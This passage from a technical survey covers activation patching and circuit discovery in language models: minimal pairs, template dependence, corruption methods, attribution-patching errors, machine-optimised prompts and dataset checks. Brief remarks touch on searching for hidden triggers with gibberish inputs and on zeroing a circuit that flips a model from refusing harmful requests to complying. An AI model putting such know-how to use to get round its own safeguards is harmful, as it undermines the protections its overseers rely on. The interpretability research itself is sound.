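When only A's cue changes, patching gives the same result in both directions and does not find B. When both cues change, patching can find B, but only by damaging if the gate is an AND gate, or by restoring if it is an OR gate. Researchers rarely know in advance which kind of gate the model contains, so it makes sense to patch in both directions.

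OR gates are a particular problem for pairs found by searching for the smallest edit. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive if it contains either "superb" or "9/10". The search needs to add only one of these to turn a negative review into a positive one, so the resulting pair shows how the classifier handles whichever cue the search added, but not the other.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate an AND gate with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". If random words replace both "Nobel" and "Peace", damaging identifies the head, the neuron and both words, but restoring a single part recovers "Prize" only if that part is the neuron.

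They suggest adding pairs that change only one of the words, to find out which word the head depends on. If only "Nobel" changes, restoring the head's output brings back "Prize", so the head now appears in the results. If only "Peace" changes, the head copies the same word in both runs, so it doesn't appear.

The neuron's clean activation is enough by itself because the model computed it from the head's clean output. Restoring an answer therefore identifies a cross-section of the circuit, a set of components that together carry all the information the later layers need, but not necessarily the whole circuit.

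In real models, some attention heads act as backups for others, like the inputs of an OR gate. When researchers disabled the heads that copy the right name in the John and Mary task, backup heads did part of the copying instead. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, a head that normally contributes 2 logits would seem to contribute only 0.6. Backup heads therefore make a component look less important when researchers damage it, but they don't hide it completely.

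### One task, different templates

If each pair shows only a local difference, results from one sentence may not apply to another that tests the same skill. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) examined this in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* using subject–verb agreement, where "The book on the table" needs a singular verb and "The books on the table" needs a plural one. They used gradients to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 pairs from different templates. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share, divided by the number that appear in either.

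In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Noise in the estimates can't easily explain this, because it would also have reduced the overlap within each group. Wu and colleagues found that circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M and in the John and Mary task.

They then tested whether a circuit from one sentence would work on another. The circuit's connections responded to the clean prompt, while all the others kept their values from the corrupted prompt. The score is the probability of the verb forms that fit the clean prompt minus the probability of the competing forms.

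| Clean and corrupted prompts | Full model | Own circuit | Other pair's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" / "The senator likes to watch television shows and" | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| "The teachers the parent" / "The teachers the parents" | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

The circuit from the senators pair reversed the score on the teachers pair, from 0.120 to −0.224, but the circuit from the teachers pair preserved 73% of the full model's score on the senators pair. The two circuits contain 712 and 754 connections and share only about 164, an overlap of 0.126.

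Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the borrowed circuit pushed the model in the wrong direction may be too strong. The corrupted prompt calls for the competing verb forms, so its score is probably negative even without the circuit, and the comparison doesn't include that score. If it was already close to −0.22, the borrowed circuit restored nothing but didn't make the score worse. Either way, the circuit failed to transfer, although one example can't show how often this happens.

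The wording of the sentences suggests a reason. In the teachers pair, the noun that changes is the last word, so the model already has the relevant information at the position where it predicts the verb. In the senators pair, the model has to carry that information across several words. The senators pair also contains a second cue, because "like" changes to "likes" along with the noun. Both pairs change the grammatical number of the subject, but they probably require different computations from the model.

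Wu and colleagues argue that it may be impossible to find one circuit that covers a whole task, because the number of possible templates is unlimited. They also tested sparse models, whose training forces most weights to zero, which might have made one circuit serve many templates. On the task of choosing the right closing quotation mark in code, the average overlap between circuits for different templates was 0.37 in an ordinary model and 0.31 in the sparse model closest to it in performance, so sparsity didn't merge the circuits.

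Those overlaps are still far above the 0.03 or so that two random circuits of the same size would have. The templates for quotation marks have much more in common than the two groups of agreement templates. Some of the shared connections may serve many tasks, but the contrast suggests that researchers should measure how far a circuit generalises instead of assuming it always or never does.

### One faithful circuit can combine several mechanisms

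Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) show in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that pooling pairs from many templates to find a single circuit for all of them can produce a circuit that works well but is still misleading.

They measured faithfulness, which is how much of the model's behaviour a circuit reproduces when everything outside it runs on corrupted activations. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the model run on the corrupted prompt. In one experiment, they combined two unrelated tasks, addition (such as "10 + 50 =") and entity binding, in which the model reads a list such as "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C" and says what a given box contains. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with each circuit limited to 5% of the model's connections.

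| Pairs used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits from the separate tasks don't work on each other's task, but the circuit from the mixture works on both. Of its connections, 28% appear in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The method had mostly combined two mechanisms, and the faithfulness scores would not have revealed this to a researcher who thought the data came from a single task.

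Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within individual tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the kind of names. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit and 200 others to test it. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer to another variant only if it lost more faithfulness than chance variation among the test prompts could explain.

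Of 136 comparisons across three models, both circuits transferred in 43, only one in 86, and neither in 7. One-way transfer can mean that one mechanism includes the other, or that the two partly overlap. The 7 cases where neither transferred are the strongest evidence of separate mechanisms. They occurred in entity binding and the John and Mary task, but not in addition or sequence completion, so rewording a task doesn't always change how the model performs it.

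In entity binding, the change can also be gradual. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B lists of eight items and varied which one the question asked about. A circuit found from questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The inputs in each pair differ only in the box named in the question, so the model's activations on the list are the same in both runs. The circuit failed even though the test left these activations intact.

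Low overlap between two circuits wasn't a reliable sign that one would fail on the other's prompts. The median overlap was 0.45 when neither circuit transferred and 0.54 when both did. Circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.45 share about 62% of their connections, so two circuits can look similar and still fail on each other's prompts. Testing transfer directly is therefore more informative than counting shared connections.

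Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples for which the same connections seem to matter, then looking for a circuit in each group. In the seven comparisons in which neither circuit transferred, this method mostly separated the two variants without being given labels for them. When at least one circuit transferred, the circuits found for its groups weren't consistently more distinct than those found for random groups. The method therefore seems useful for detecting large differences in mechanism, but it can't yet establish that a set of examples relies on a single mechanism.

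### When the contrasting texts don't match

If closely matched pairs reveal so little, the second text may not need to resemble the first. In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) tested this with sets of texts instead of individual pairs. Their method connects sparse autoencoder features in different layers that are active together and point in similar directions. It keeps the 30 connections that best distinguish prompts showing a behaviour from a contrast set. To reduce the behaviour, it shifts the model's activations using the directions of the selected features.

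The researchers kept the target prompts the same and changed only the contrast set. The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B on toxic text and sycophancy (here, agreeing with an opinion the user has expressed). Overlap compares the connections with those from the original contrast set. The effect is the fall in the average toxicity score or in the probability of the sycophantic answer.

| Contrast set | Toxicity: overlap | Toxicity: effect | Sycophancy: overlap | Sycophancy: effect |
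|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.167 | 1 | 0.070 |
| New sample of similar texts | 0.82 | 0.191 | 0.20 | 0.014 |
| Wikipedia text | 0.36 | 0.170 | 0 | 0 |
| General web text | 0.07 | 0.118 | 0 | 0 |

For toxicity, changing the contrast set changed the circuit much more than the effect. With general web text as the contrast set, only 7% of the connections in either circuit appeared in both, but the method kept about 70% of its effect. The method averages the directions of the features it selects, and different features can have similar average directions. This is another reason not to treat low overlap as proof that two circuits do different things.

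For sycophancy, unrelated text made the method fail completely. Saadatinia and colleagues attribute this to format, since the sycophancy prompts are multiple-choice questions and the Wikipedia and web texts are not. Features that respond to answer options therefore distinguish the two sets just as well as sycophancy features do, and may take up most of the 30 places. Toxicity is easier to isolate because almost any ordinary text lacks it.

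Even a new sample of similar prompts reduced the effect on sycophancy from 0.070 to 0.014, below the 0.02 that the researchers treat as meaningful. The original effect was also small, so the sycophancy results are less certain than those for toxicity. The method also selects connections because features are active together, without patching between runs, so it supports a general point about contrasts but doesn't measure how patching would behave.

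### Which claims each kind of pair supports

A minimal pair can be read as a controlled experiment that isolates a variable by keeping everything else the same, or as a description of only a local difference between two sentences. The evidence supports both readings, but for different claims. The circuit found from the senators pair reproduced 95% of the full model's score on that pair, so the local result was sound. The same circuit failed on the teachers pair, even though both pairs are supposed to isolate the same variable.

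Less similar texts don't solve this problem, because they add differences that the researcher hasn't chosen. With the sycophancy prompts, one of those differences was the multiple-choice format. Many narrow pairs with varied surrounding sentences work better. Researchers should also compare the circuits from different templates before averaging, since averaging can combine separate mechanisms.

| Kind of pair | What a positive result supports | What remains uncertain |
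|---|---|---|
| One narrow pair | The components respond to this change in this sentence | Whether they do so in other sentences |
| Many narrow pairs from one template | They do so for many words in that template | Whether the wording matters |
| Narrow pairs from several templates, analysed separately | Components that recur are likely to have a more general role | How the model handles other templates |
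| Wide pairs, with everything outside the circuit damaged | The circuit is sufficient for the behaviour on these prompts | Whether it contains one mechanism or several |
| Unmatched texts | The components distinguish the two sets | Which of the many differences they respond to |

Negative results need even more care, because a component that scores zero on the Merkel and Biden pair isn't necessarily irrelevant to the answer. It may respond equally to both names, or a backup may compensate for it. To claim that the model doesn't need the component, a researcher has to test pairs that change the component's activation and patch in both directions.

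## How unnatural text and selection for large effects distort results

A pair can isolate the right variable and still give misleading results. If one input is unlike anything in the training data, the model may process it in an unusual way, and patching will then map that unusual processing. If a search chose the pair for its very large effect, the result may not hold for ordinary edits. A search that rewards only output change tends to cause both problems.

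### Noise compared with a replacement word

Zhang and Nanda compared token replacement with its main alternative, adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key tokens. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, so the altered embeddings no longer correspond to any word.

On their 145 pairs of facts, they corrupted the subject (such as the landmark) and, at its last token, restored the MLPs of five neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when they corrupted the subject with noise, but the peak hardly stood out when they used replacement words. They also tried other numbers of layers, and the noise peak was 2 to 5 times as high as the replacement peak.

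Which token mattered most also depended on the method. Measured by logit difference, the total effect at the subject's last token was 1.22 times that at its middle tokens under replacement, but 0.77 times under noise.

Part of the sharp peak comes from restoring several layers together. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, the joint effect at the peak was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the layers' separate effects. Restoring one layer at a time produced only a weak peak.

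The higher peak may be correct. Noise, like a wide pair, may also destroy what the model computes about landmarks in general, so the restored layers have more to repair.

For the second comparison, Zhang and Nanda used 500 sentences from the John and Mary task with GPT-2 small. They either changed the second "John" to "Mary" or added noise to it, then restored one attention head at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. The table shows how many heads of the known circuit each method detected when the metric was probability.

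| Kind of head | What it does | In the circuit | Replacement | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | Copies a name to the answer | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Duplicate token | Detects a repeated name | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| S-inhibition | Steers the name movers away from the repeated name | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Negative name mover | Makes the right answer less likely | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Induction | Also helps to detect the repetition | 2 | 1 | 1 |

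Each method found six of the thirteen heads, but not the same six. Their results were more similar with the logit difference, where both found the same number of heads of each kind, except possibly duplicate-token heads. Both still missed most of the name movers, which suggests that corrupting this one token in either way is not enough to find the whole circuit.

Noise also made head 10 in layer 0 look harmful. This head normally helps by attending from the second "John" to the first, but this pattern largely disappeared under noise, and restoring the head seemed to make the model worse.

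Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's internal mechanisms, and they looked for signs of this in the name mover heads. On clean prompts, the heads gave the right name an average attention of 0.58. On prompts with a replacement, they behaved the same way with the two names swapped. On prompts with noise, they split their attention between "Mary" (0.26) and the first "John" (0.21).

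That split is weak evidence by itself, because an intact mechanism might also produce it when the model doesn't detect which name appears twice. A repair test is more convincing. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' output recovered the full logit difference after a replacement (a share of 1.04), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). In the noise case, the name movers didn't respond normally even with their usual signal restored.

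Zhang and Nanda think noise could conceivably produce illusory results, but a result obtained with noise isn't necessarily illusory, and they don't claim that it is. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, replacement gave a sharper peak than noise. They keep noise as an alternative for prompts with no suitable replacement of the same length.

### Why a large output change helps

The formula for the share restored divides by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. An error of 0.1 logits is 50% of a gap of 0.2, but 2.5% of a gap of 4.

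Patching itself is exact for a given pair, so such errors come from other sources, including rounding and the gradient shortcut for estimating patching effects. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that stores values between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125, so rounding alone can shift a logit difference by about 0.1.

Within one pair, a small gap doesn't change the order of the components, because the formula divides every score by the same number. But small gaps can distort the result when researchers average over pairs. For example, if two pairs have gaps of 0.2 and 4, and each has an error of 0.1 in the same direction, averaging the two shares gives an error of (50% + 2.5%) / 2, or about 26%. Adding up the logits before dividing reduces the error to 0.2 / 4.2, or about 5%. However, this gives the large-gap pair twenty times the weight, so a few extreme pairs can determine the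 result for a whole dataset.

A natural replacement can produce a larger gap than noise does, because the replacement supplies evidence for another answer, while noise mostly removes the evidence for the right one. In the experiment with names, the probability of the original answer averaged 0.13 after noise and 0.03 after a replacement.

But when the metric is the probability of the right answer, a large fall can hide heads that work against that answer, because little probability is left for them to remove. After a replacement, such a head could lower the probability by at most 0.03, and the detection threshold was a fall of 0.027. Zhang and Nanda's method therefore missed one of the two negative name movers, whose effect was −0.022. When they replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005 and the method missed both heads, although the logit difference still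 revealed them.

### When a pair is the most extreme of thousands

When a search tests thousands of edits and keeps the one that changes the output most, it is a mistake to treat that edit as typical. The measured change is still accurate, and running the two inputs again gives the same logits.

Suppose the possible edits to a sentence change a model's output by normally distributed amounts, with a mean of 0.5 logits and a standard deviation of 1. The largest change among 10,000 edits will be about 4.35 logits, which is 3.85 standard deviations above the mean. That is nearly nine times the average effect, even though nothing is special about the sentence or the model.

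The winning edit will usually have a smaller effect in another sentence because of regression to the mean. Some of its effect comes from the words themselves and some from how they happen to interact with the rest of the sentence. If these two parts vary equally and independently, about half of the winner's lead comes from that interaction, so the same change of words in a new sentence should shift the output by about 0.5 + 3.85 / 2 = 2.4 logits. Selecting the winner also affects patching, because components that happen to amplify the edit in the winning sentence will rank higher there than they would elsewhere.

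Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, show a related effect for single prompts. They took 371 questions with known answers and searched for ten-token prompts that would make a small Llama model give each answer. Many of the prompts found with GCG, which scores prompts only by the answer's probability, made the model far more confident than the real questions did. They were also much less fluent.

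Adding the prompt's own probability to the objective brought confidence back to about the level of the real questions, but the prompts were still noticeably less fluent. Nando Tezoh and colleagues therefore stopped looking for the best prompt and sampled prompts instead. Their program proposes a small change to the current prompt *q*, giving *q′*, and accepts it with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{\pi(q')\,Q(q \mid q')}{\pi(q)\,Q(q' \mid q)}\right) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \pi(q) = P(\text{answer} \mid q)\,P(q)$$

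*Q* is the probability of proposing a change, and the two *Q* terms correct for changes that the program proposes more often in one direction than in the other. Suppose these terms cancel, and a change makes the answer twice as likely but the prompt ten times less likely. The program accepts the change with a probability of 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, while the change would always score better under GCG's objective.

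Over many steps, the program visits prompts in proportion to π, so its final prompt should be fairly typical rather than extreme. The sampled prompts were the most fluent of those compared, and the model was slightly less confident on them than on the real questions. Sampling may not be the only reason for these results, because it started from a question written by a model trained to generate questions from answers, while the competing searches started from random tokens.

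Researchers could adapt the idea to search for pairs by sampling edits that change the output and read naturally, then reporting the spread of their effects. This adaptation is untested and would still favour effective edits. To estimate the effect of a typical edit, a researcher has to choose edits without looking at the output.

### When the gradient estimate fails

Large effects also cause a problem for attribution patching, which uses gradients instead of running every patch. The method assumes that the output changes linearly as an activation moves from its value in one run to its value in the other. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) worked out when this assumption fails.

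If δ is the shift in a component's activation between the two runs, the estimate (the gradient times δ) misses the true effect by

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

*H* is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the metric curves as the activation changes. If this curvature changes smoothly, the remainder Φ grows no faster than the cube of the shift.

In one dimension, suppose the gradient is 1 and the second derivative is 0.5. For a shift of 0.4, the estimate is 0.4 and the curvature term is ½ × 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.04, or 10% of the estimate. For a shift of 4, the estimate and the curvature term are both 4, so a shift ten times as large makes the relative error ten times as large. This works against the benefit of a large gap, which reduces the relative size only of errors that don't grow with it.

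Most of the curvature comes from the layers after the component. Across three model families, Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the component's own curvature produced errors above 750%.

Attribution patching can badly misrank an important head. In GPT-2's circuit for the John and Mary task, head 11 in layer 4 has the seventh-largest true effect of 144 heads, at 0.765. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, so a researcher who kept only the top 20 would have missed it. Adding the curvature term raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

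The next table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The last column gives the error after splitting the shift into five steps and correcting each one. In the years task, the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1742 to the year 17".

| Task and model | Change to the prompt | Attribution patching | Curvature added | Five steps |
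|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 | another name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Names, Pythia-410M | another name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Names, Llama 3.1 8B | another name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Years, GPT-2 | random token | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Years, Llama 3.1 8B | random token | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Facts, Gemma 2 2B | random token | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Facts, Llama 3.1 8B | random token | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

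Because the task changes along with the kind of edit, these results don't establish that random tokens cause the largest errors. On Llama, the error for years with a random token is no larger than the error for names. In a more direct comparison on Gemma 2 2B, random tokens had the smallest median error, at 7.4%, compared with 16.1% for activations taken from another prompt and 18.3% for activations set to zero. On Pythia-1B, random tokens were by far the worst, at 42.6%, which Zhang and Wang connect with unusually large activation shifts. The Pythia-1B result is based on only 320 measurements.

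The estimate's accuracy therefore depends on how far the *activations* move and how sharply the rest of the network curves along the way. Zhang and Wang didn't measure the distance between the texts, which is probably a poor substitute. In the Pythia-410M row, swapping one ordinary name for another shifted the activations so far that a single curvature correction made the estimates worse.

They suggest comparing the size of the curvature term with the estimate itself and correcting the components where that ratio is high. On Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. For a single pair with a short list of candidate heads, running the actual patches is simpler.

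### How models process machine-optimised prompts

*Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe et al., 2023) found that many natural prompts have unintelligible counterparts that make a model behave similarly, and that these counterparts also work on other models. If a model processes both kinds of prompt alike, researchers could learn about ordinary text by studying unintelligible text, but later evidence on whether it does is mixed.

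Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, optimised ten-token prompts until the model continued them exactly as it continued a passage from Wikipedia. They then deleted, replaced and shuffled tokens in both kinds of prompt. In one case, the passage ends with "Slant Magazine wrote" and an opening quotation mark, and Pythia-6.9B continues it with "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." The optimised prompt is gibberish, but it contains "critics" and also ends with an opening quotation mark.

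That pattern was common. The last token usually led naturally into the continuation, and almost any replacement for it ruined the result. Some earlier tokens were keywords that only a related word could replace, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". Others were fillers, where some token had to be present but hundreds of unrelated ones would work, and the remaining tokens had no effect.

The table compares 208 optimised prompts with the natural ones. Similarity measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the continuation after shuffling matches the one before shuffling.

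| Test on Pythia-6.9B | Optimised prompts | Natural prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Could lose at least one token | 73% | over 99% |
| Average loss when shortened | 2.6 of 10 tokens | 23.8 of about 39 |
| Similarity after shuffling every token | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Similarity after shuffling all but the last | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The model also ignores much of a natural prompt, so broken text partly reveals behaviour that also occurs with ordinary text. However, these tests measured only behaviour, and the model can produce the same words from two prompts through different internal computations.

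Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, tested two small OPT models on factual questions, using templates written by people and five-token templates produced by an optimiser. They measured the overlap in active MLP neurons between pairs of templates, on a scale from 0 to 100. The overlap was 33 to 66 for templates of the same kind and 13 to 26 for templates of different kinds. On OPT-1.3b, human templates that activated similar neurons also tended to give the same answers (a correlation of 0.60), but the correlation was only 0.13 between human and optimised templates. Kervadec and colleagues suggest that the models have developed a separate pathway for unnatural text.

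*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) tested a wider range of models and reached a less dramatic conclusion. A simple classifier could tell optimised prompts from natural ones using a small number of activation values at the last token. The researchers expected optimised prompts to depend more heavily on those values, so they set them to zero and measured how much the model's ten most likely next tokens changed. In most layers, the change was about the same for both kinds of prompt. The two kinds produce different activations, but this doesn't establish that the model processes them by separate mechanisms.

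Traces of unnatural text are a problem for patching even if the model uses the same mechanism for natural and optimised prompts. Patching between the two transfers these traces along with whatever determines the answer.

A pair of equally unnatural prompts largely avoids this problem. In one of Rakotonirina and colleagues' optimised prompts, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the continuation from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". The surrounding tokens are nonsense, but they are identical in both prompts, so the pair still isolates the effect of changing the city. Such clean results are rare, since only about 3% of the replacements in the study changed just one word of the continuation.

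### What a model can do and what it usually does

The Phoenix pair shows that the model can connect a city with its state or country even when the text has hardly any grammar. Well-written templates would not reveal this. Unnatural inputs are valuable for questions like this that one example can settle. If a researcher claims that a neuron responds only to phrases that introduce an example, the misspelling "exmaple" is enough to refute it. If a developer claims that no input will make a model produce a certain output, one gibberish string that does so disproves the claim, however improbable the string.

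A hidden trigger may never occur in an ordinary dataset, and a component may respond most strongly to text that nobody has written. A search that penalizes disfluent text can miss both, so someone looking for triggers has good reason to leave out the penalty.

Optimised prompts can also reveal knowledge that ordinary questions don't. In Kervadec and colleagues' tests, OPT-1.3b gave the right answer 28.8% of the time with human templates and 46.1% with optimised ones. Part of the gain may come from templates favouring common answers, because the optimiser trained each template on other facts of the same kind. One template for naming the continent of a place contains the word "Antarctica", which probably makes that answer more likely for every place. Even without this bias, a gain would show only that the model can retrieve more facts than it usually does.

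To learn what a model *usually* does, a researcher needs inputs that resemble its usual ones and are chosen without regard to the result. Suppose a search finds a one-word edit that flips a classifier's label on a film review. This proves that such an edit exists, but the search could have found it whether one-word replacements flip the label 2% of the time or 0.01%. To estimate the rate, the researcher could make 300 random but natural one-word replacements in ordinary reviews. If six of them flip the label, the rate is about 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 4%.

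In circuit analysis, patching between two optimised prompts can show that an attention head is able to carry the name of a city to the answer. To test whether it does so when someone asks about Phoenix in plain English, researchers need to patch the same head between two ordinary sentences.

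## Checking a set of pairs before relying on it

Patching between ordinary sentences avoids the worst distortions, and a researcher can catch many of the others by checking the pairs before drawing conclusions. The order of the steps matters because a researcher who has seen the results can easily adjust an earlier choice to fit those results.

1. State the variable. Write down the property that should differ between the two inputs, the properties that should stay the same, and the two expected answers.
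2. Set limits on the number of changed tokens and on the cross-entropy of *both* texts. A small, natural edit to a garbled original still gives two garbled texts.
3. Generate candidates by more than one route. Templates cover only cues that someone already suspects, while gradient searches tend to find shortcuts.
4. Filter the candidates, and record how many pairs each filter removes.
5. Test the remaining edits on pairs that played no part in choosing them, alongside control edits.
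6. Report the trade-off: the limits, any weights, and the candidates that would have won under slightly different ones.

Changing the random seed is not enough to produce held-out pairs. A template with 20 subjects and 20 other nouns has only 400 combinations, so two random samples of 200 will share about 100 of them. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer components, excludes existing prompts when it creates its validation set and keeps a separate test set sealed.

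It also helps to hold out whole templates. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied agreement in Pythia models with pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". They used 400 pairs to find components and 192 others to test them. Their final circuit for Pythia-1B, with 18 neurons and one attention head, also worked on other sentence structures and on text from Wikipedia. But the agreement circuits that Wu and colleagues found in GPT-2 small depended heavily on the template, so researchers have to test for each model whether a circuit transfers to other templates.

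### CircuitKIT's pre-flight checks

CircuitKIT automates part of the filtering. When a user loads a dataset from Hugging Face, an online repository, the toolkit can grade it before using any compute to find a circuit. Green means the dataset passes, yellow means the results may be noisy, and red means the data is unsuitable. Seth and colleagues count eight core checks but name only seven, and they add others that depend on the type of dataset.

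| Check | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Both prompts have the same number of tokens | Patching compares the activations of unrelated words |
| Each answer is a single token | The metric reads only the first token, so "New York" and "New Delhi" get the same score |
| The model answers correctly often enough | The researcher maps how the model does a task that it can't do |
| The logit difference is large enough | Dividing by a gap close to zero turns small errors into huge scores |
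| The answers are balanced | If "are" is nearly always right, a component that always favours "are" seems to handle agreement |
| Pairs are unique | Repeated pairs exaggerate the sample size and can end up in both the discovery and test sets |
| Corruptions keep to their stated effect on length | A faulty corruption method misaligns pairs throughout the dataset |

Accuracy can mislead if it counts each prompt separately. Early in training, the models that Yao and colleagues studied always preferred singular verbs. On a balanced set, such a model gets half the prompts right, which looks like partial competence. Yao and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the model gets both prompts right, and by this measure no model reached 2% at that stage.

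Checking the logit difference matters most when scoring single pairs. Wu and colleagues measured how far a circuit's behaviour departs from the full model's, divided by the gap in logit difference between the clean and corrupted prompts. A score of 0 is a perfect match. On one agreement pair, a circuit with 31 connections scored 0.27, but a larger circuit scored about 80. Such extreme scores usually came from pairs with almost no gap. Before the division, those circuits were not unusually far from the full model.

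None of the seven named checks measures fluency, the size of the edit or its meaning, so a gibberish prompt of the right length that flips the answer could pass them all. For corruptions that CircuitKIT generates itself, users can add checks on the label and on how far the text's embedding moves, although embeddings reflect changes such as negation poorly.

In a test on harmful and benign requests, CircuitKIT's alignment filter removed 69 of 334 rows. The removed rows are worth reading because they show which kinds of request the result no longer covers.

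### Control edits

A model may react to almost any edit, so a large output change doesn't establish that the intended variable caused it. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence in each question, the model changed 14.1% of its answers, about seven fewer questions, so the 14.9% figure alone is weak evidence of gender bias.

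For a fairer comparison, they match the size of the two edits. If a gender swap changes 3% of the tokens, a language model has to write a paraphrase that also changes 3%, give or take half a percentage point. If it fails 50 times, they keep the closest attempt that doesn't exceed the target.

Yang and colleagues used controls of this kind to re-examine an earlier study of how patients' gender and writing style affect medical advice. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and chance would produce about six at the usual 5% threshold. The same approach found clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies, so the controls don't hide every effect.

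The comparison works best when the researcher subtracts the control edit's effect from the target edit's effect on each prompt, then tests whether the average difference is above zero. Yang and colleagues found this test far more sensitive with measures of the whole output distribution than with the flip rate.

For patching, the control edit also has to preserve the token count, which rules out another baseline, adding an irrelevant sentence at the start of the prompt.

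A random edit of equal size shows how much the output changes when the text is merely damaged. If the chosen edit changes the output only slightly more, the model may be reacting to the disruption.

A second language model should check fluency, preferably one unrelated to the model that wrote the edits, since a related model may misjudge them. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) describes the same problem with labels, where a judge related to the generator can overestimate or underestimate the flip rate.

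Readers should then check that the intended meaning changed by comparing both texts, without seeing the model's answers, and describing the difference in their own words. This would expose an edit that brings in the wrong sense of "rash". More than one reader should do this, because readers can disagree. In *Truth or Twist?*, agreement between annotators was 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With two equally common labels, that means agreeing on about 78% of texts.

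The last control is to repeat the analysis with neighbouring candidates on the Pareto frontier. If the conclusion changes when the limit on edited tokens rises from one to two, it depends on an arbitrary choice.

Patching needs its own controls. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends also patching unrelated activations, which should have little effect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each circuit with random sets of connections matched to it.

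### CircuitKIT's robustness score

The pre-flight checks judge the data before anyone has found a circuit. CircuitKIT's robustness score tests the circuit afterwards on edited versions of the data. For each kind of edit *c*, it reports

$$r_c = \frac{y^{(c)}}{y^{(0)}} \qquad\qquad \text{drop} = 1 - r_c$$

Here $y^{(0)}$ is the circuit's score on the original data and $y^{(c)}$ is its score on the edited data, both measured with everything outside the circuit patched. A robust circuit has a ratio close to 1.

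The edits come from CircuitKIT's own corruption strategies. Paraphrases and distractors test whether the circuit still works when the wording changes, while the three kinds of swaps test whether it also works with a different contrast. For example, a circuit found by replacing France with Italy should also work when France is replaced with Spain. CircuitKIT reports each ratio separately, since an average could hide one complete failure.

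The formula uses only the circuit's raw score, so the ratio can be low because a paraphrase makes the task harder for the whole model. Suppose a paraphrase lowers the circuit's logit difference from 3.0 to 2.1, for a ratio of 0.7. If the full model's logit difference also falls, from 3.2 to 2.2, the circuit still reproduces about 95% of it. Researchers should therefore calculate the full model's ratio too.

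In Seth and colleagues' test on harmful requests, the drop was 0.00 for paraphrases and 0.05 for role swaps. The toolkit rejected variants that changed the length, which presumably excluded distractors. Seth and colleagues warn that their strategies may find nothing to change in safety-related prompts, and an unchanged prompt always gives a ratio of 1. Counting the prompts that changed would show whether this explains the 0.00.

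A circuit with a high ratio may still fail other tests. When the researchers set everything outside the same circuit to zero, the model's preference on harmful requests changed from refusing to complying.

### Worked example: "The keys to the cabinet"

The original input is "The keys to the cabinet", which a model should continue with "are" rather than "is". The variable is the subject's grammatical number. The rest of the wording and the token count should stay the same. The figures in this example are invented unless a source is named.

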